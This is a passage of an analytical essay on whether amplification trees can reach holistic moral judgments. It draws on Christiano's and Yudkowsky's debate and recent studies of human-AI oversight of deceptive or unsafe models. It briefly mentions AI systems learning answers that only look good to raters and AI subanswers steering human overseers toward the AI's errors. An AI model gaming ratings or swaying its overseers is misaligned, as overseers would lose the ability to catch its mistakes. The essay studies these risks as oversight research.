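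This reply shows that holism alone is not enough to prove that no possible tree could reach a given verdict. But somebody would have to write the program, and nobody knows how to write down the procedure by which the mother in Murdoch's example came to see her daughter-in-law differently. The tree could also be enormous. If a second of human thought takes a trillion elementary steps and a node can carry out ten of them in its fifteen minutes, simulating that second would take 100 billion nodes, or 25 billion hours of work.

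Such a tree would also lose the benefit of having good people in it. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine training many moral people to operate a Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program by changing one symbol at a time. If the program does something terrible, the operators' goodness won't prevent it, because none of them knows what the symbols are for. Letting them break the rules wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell when they should. An AI is aligned, roughly, if it is trying to do what people want, and Yudkowsky's example shows that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He thought Christiano's argument needed a narrower assumption that was true.

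Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but he thought a system becomes misaligned because something inside it is optimising for the wrong thing. He hoped to build weak agents that do no such optimising, combine them in ways that don't introduce any, and repeat the process. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far thinking can be divided, and he wanted to settle it by testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

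However, a moral tree can go wrong without optimising for anything bad. Every node in Maya's first tree meant well, yet together they gave the root a false picture of her promise. Yudkowsky's example is most worrying for trees that divide the work very finely. Maya's nodes know what a promise is, and her root can read five replies and question any of them. A node that sees only ten words, or carries out ten steps of a simulation, is much more like one of the operators.

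Christiano himself gave an example of a judgment that a tree cannot reach. He imagined that his brain contains a random function f that gives 0 or 1 for every string of zeros and ones. The only way to learn f's value for a string is to read him the string, one digit per second, and ask. If each node has N seconds, a tree can find the value for any string of up to N digits. For a string of N + 1 digits, it can only guess, however many nodes it has, because no node has time to hear the whole string and a random function's values for shorter strings reveal nothing about its values for longer ones. With fifteen minutes for each node, the limit is 900 digits.

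If we replace the digits with the facts of a moral case, we get the purest form of the holist's objection, in which the verdict depends on all the facts together and there are too many for any one node to take in. This doesn't affect Maya's case, which takes less than a minute to read. It might affect a long custody dispute, where the right decision depends on how hundreds of small incidents fit together. Moral judgment isn't random, so we can learn something about long cases from people's verdicts on short ones, and X might extend the pattern correctly. But to check that it had, researchers would need someone who had taken in the whole of a long case.

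### An assistant that asks

Christiano was not very worried that f might hold information about a person's values. He thought an AI could do well knowing only that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control of the systems they build, and don't want those systems to fall behind competitors. Such an AI could keep people safe and in charge, and learn the rest of their values from them later.

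The FAQ accordingly sets a modest aim for amplification, which is to build an assistant that tries only to help its operators and never to manipulate them. It says the agenda does not aim for assistants that can make centuries' worth of philosophical progress or solve the problem of specifying human values. The assistant would instead learn which actions people approve of in the short term, and an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of an attempt to kill them.

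On this view, a good assistant would leave Maya's question for her to answer. It would read her story, notice what her brother said about the doctors, and ask her whether that changes how she sees her promise. She would make the judgment herself, so nobody would have to break it into subquestions.

A long chain of assistants might still distort what she wants. If each of 100 layers passed on her wishes with 99 percent accuracy, overall accuracy would fall to about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The FAQ proposes training every assistant to be extremely cautious about whether it is helping, and to check with whoever is above it when unsure, so that a question can go all the way up to a person. Christiano's intuition is that this disposition has a simple core that an AI could learn, and that an AI with some of it would want more. The FAQ adds that he would be far more pessimistic about the whole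 agenda if this were wrong.

But an assistant needs some moral judgment to know when to ask. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives the example of an AI that is driving a virtuous person to an important meeting and could save time by running over a pigeon. It matters a lot whether this is one of a city's many pigeons or the last male passenger pigeon. An assistant that checked about every pigeon would be useless, so it has to know enough context to check only about the important ones. The critique argues that sending every assistant the full context would defeat the purpose of the scheme, which is that only the top agent should have to think about the overall picture.

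In the discussion below the critique, someone working with Ought suggested that designers could isolate the moral problems in very specific questions and test those especially thoroughly. This would help with questions that are plainly moral, but not if the root dismissed the remark about the doctors as family background. An isolated question would also need its context, as Q₁ did.

The modest aim offers less to anyone who was interested in amplification as a way to improve moral thinking. Christiano had presented HCH as a model of a person's enlightened judgment. Still, the FAQ estimates that 1,000 competent people could make substantial progress in ten years on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, and suggests that an AI assistant might deliver similar benefits faster and more cheaply. At 2,000 working hours a year each, those people would put in 20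 million hours, or 80 million fifteen-minute turns. But they would also learn from one another and change their minds over the ten years, which no node does.

Wei Dai doubted that philosophy would benefit as much as other work. He expected AI to help first and most with activities that people understand in mathematical terms, such as scientific computation, chess and finding proofs. He thought moral philosophy might be among the last to benefit, because it is hard to understand what people are doing when they try to work out their values, or to recognise a correct answer. He also worried that the person at the core of the scheme may not know what their values are or how to find out. Worse, they may think they know and be wrong, which he suspected was true of most people.

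Christiano granted that AI might speed up technology more than philosophy, but thought Dai overestimated the difference. He tentatively thought that mistakes in philosophy would do only modest harm over the next "subjective century", roughly a century's worth of experience, which might take less calendar time if AI speeds up thinking. He believed more firmly that people should treat the difficulty of philosophy and the control of AI as separate problems. The FAQ similarly says that a world run by philosophically incompetent humans would still be better than one in which an AI had killed everybody.

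That may be the right priority, but it doesn't answer Dai's prediction. If moral judgment is hard to break into subquestions, systems that improve by doing so will improve less at ethics than at mathematics, where people can check each step. Dai based his worry on people's poor understanding of moral philosophy, and holism would give him another reason for it.

### What are the alternatives?

Maya may well decide on her own, tired and upset, without considering half of what a tree would bring up. A tree that misses some interactions between her reasons could still give her better advice than she would give herself. Christiano and colleagues compare amplification to human organisations, which often do much better than individuals. They think copies of X should be easier to coordinate than employees, because the copies have no office politics or conflicting interests and can work one after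 another when a job is hard to do in parallel. This is a fair point about ordinary work, but the organisations that settle moral questions, such as the commission on which Jonsen served, usually let every member consider the whole issue.

Other ways of training AI have problems too. If people rate an AI's finished answers, it may learn to give answers that only look good. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour. Christiano and colleagues object that it needs an accurate model of how people think, and that behaviour alone can't identify the correct model because nobody observes people's true preferences. Both methods avoid the need to break moral questions into subquestions, but they don't provide known correct answers to those questions.

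There is little evidence about how amplification would compare in practice. Amplification is a form of scalable oversight, meaning methods that stretch limited human supervision. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. Some experiments, however, compare people, AI systems and combinations of the two.

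Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that AI oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". They assembled 3,957 questions of the sort overseers face, such as whether a model is being deceptive or an AI agent's plan is unsafe. The most common answer from three people was right on 62.5 percent of them, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. The human answer was right and Sonnet's wrong on 12.7 percent, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78 percent.

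Shi and colleagues also tested a method that resembles a tree with a person at the root. Gemini split each question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers for the person to review. With this help, people's accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 percent overall. But it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, and rose by 11.5 points on those it got right. The subanswers seem to have drawn people towards Gemini's view whether or not it was correct. In one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, which left people mostly reviewing its work. They caution that comparing these conditions doesn't establish what caused the differences.

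The method met the claimed standard that subanswers need only help "at all", but people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, and correcting those mistakes is the main reason to include them. People had less to add in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, and combining their judgments with the AI's was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than using the AI alone.

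The form of AI help may matter more than whether the work is split. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by AI. An AI checker was right on 87.7 percent. Accuracy rose to 89.3 percent when the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people voted on the other 280. It rose to 91.3 percent when those people could see the evidence the AI had found. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict as well made them trust it too much. With the evidence alone, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and no worse on those it had misjudged. But the evidence stopped helping as people became more practised.

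A moral tree could follow this example by having nodes report facts and comparable cases instead of verdicts. The node for Maya's promise would write "He told her that the doctors advised secrecy, and they had not" and leave the root to decide what follows. The root would have more weighing to do, but it would be less likely to adopt a node's mistake without noticing.

Jain and colleagues also argue that people will stay necessary however good AI becomes, because human values keep changing and people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions about human preferences. They think an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. An online critic replied that a committee is a physical system, so an AI good at predicting such systems could predict the committee's decision and nobody would need to meet. Sophie Bridgers answered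 for the group that some human input would still be necessary to check the predictions, and that it would be paternalistic for an AI to ignore human disagreement on the grounds that it knew best.

Bridgers seems right about the need to check. If people are the source of information about values, it matters what researchers ask them. Someone who hears Maya's whole story and gives a verdict shows how they weigh promises against honesty when a lie is involved. Answers to separate questions about promises and about honesty may not contain that information, and an AI trained only on those answers would have to guess it. Holism is therefore a reason to collect judgments of whole cases, even for people who reject trees and want an AI to learn human values directly.

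The argument from preferences covers only part of ethics, however. People may be the authorities on what they want, but Maya wants to know what she ought to do, and a majority could be wrong about that. Jain and colleagues say there may already be no good way to get reliable reference answers to moral reasoning questions. Without them, researchers can't repeat Shi and colleagues' comparison on cases like Maya's, so they can't tell whether a tree's subanswers improve the root's judgment or only make it agree with the nodes.
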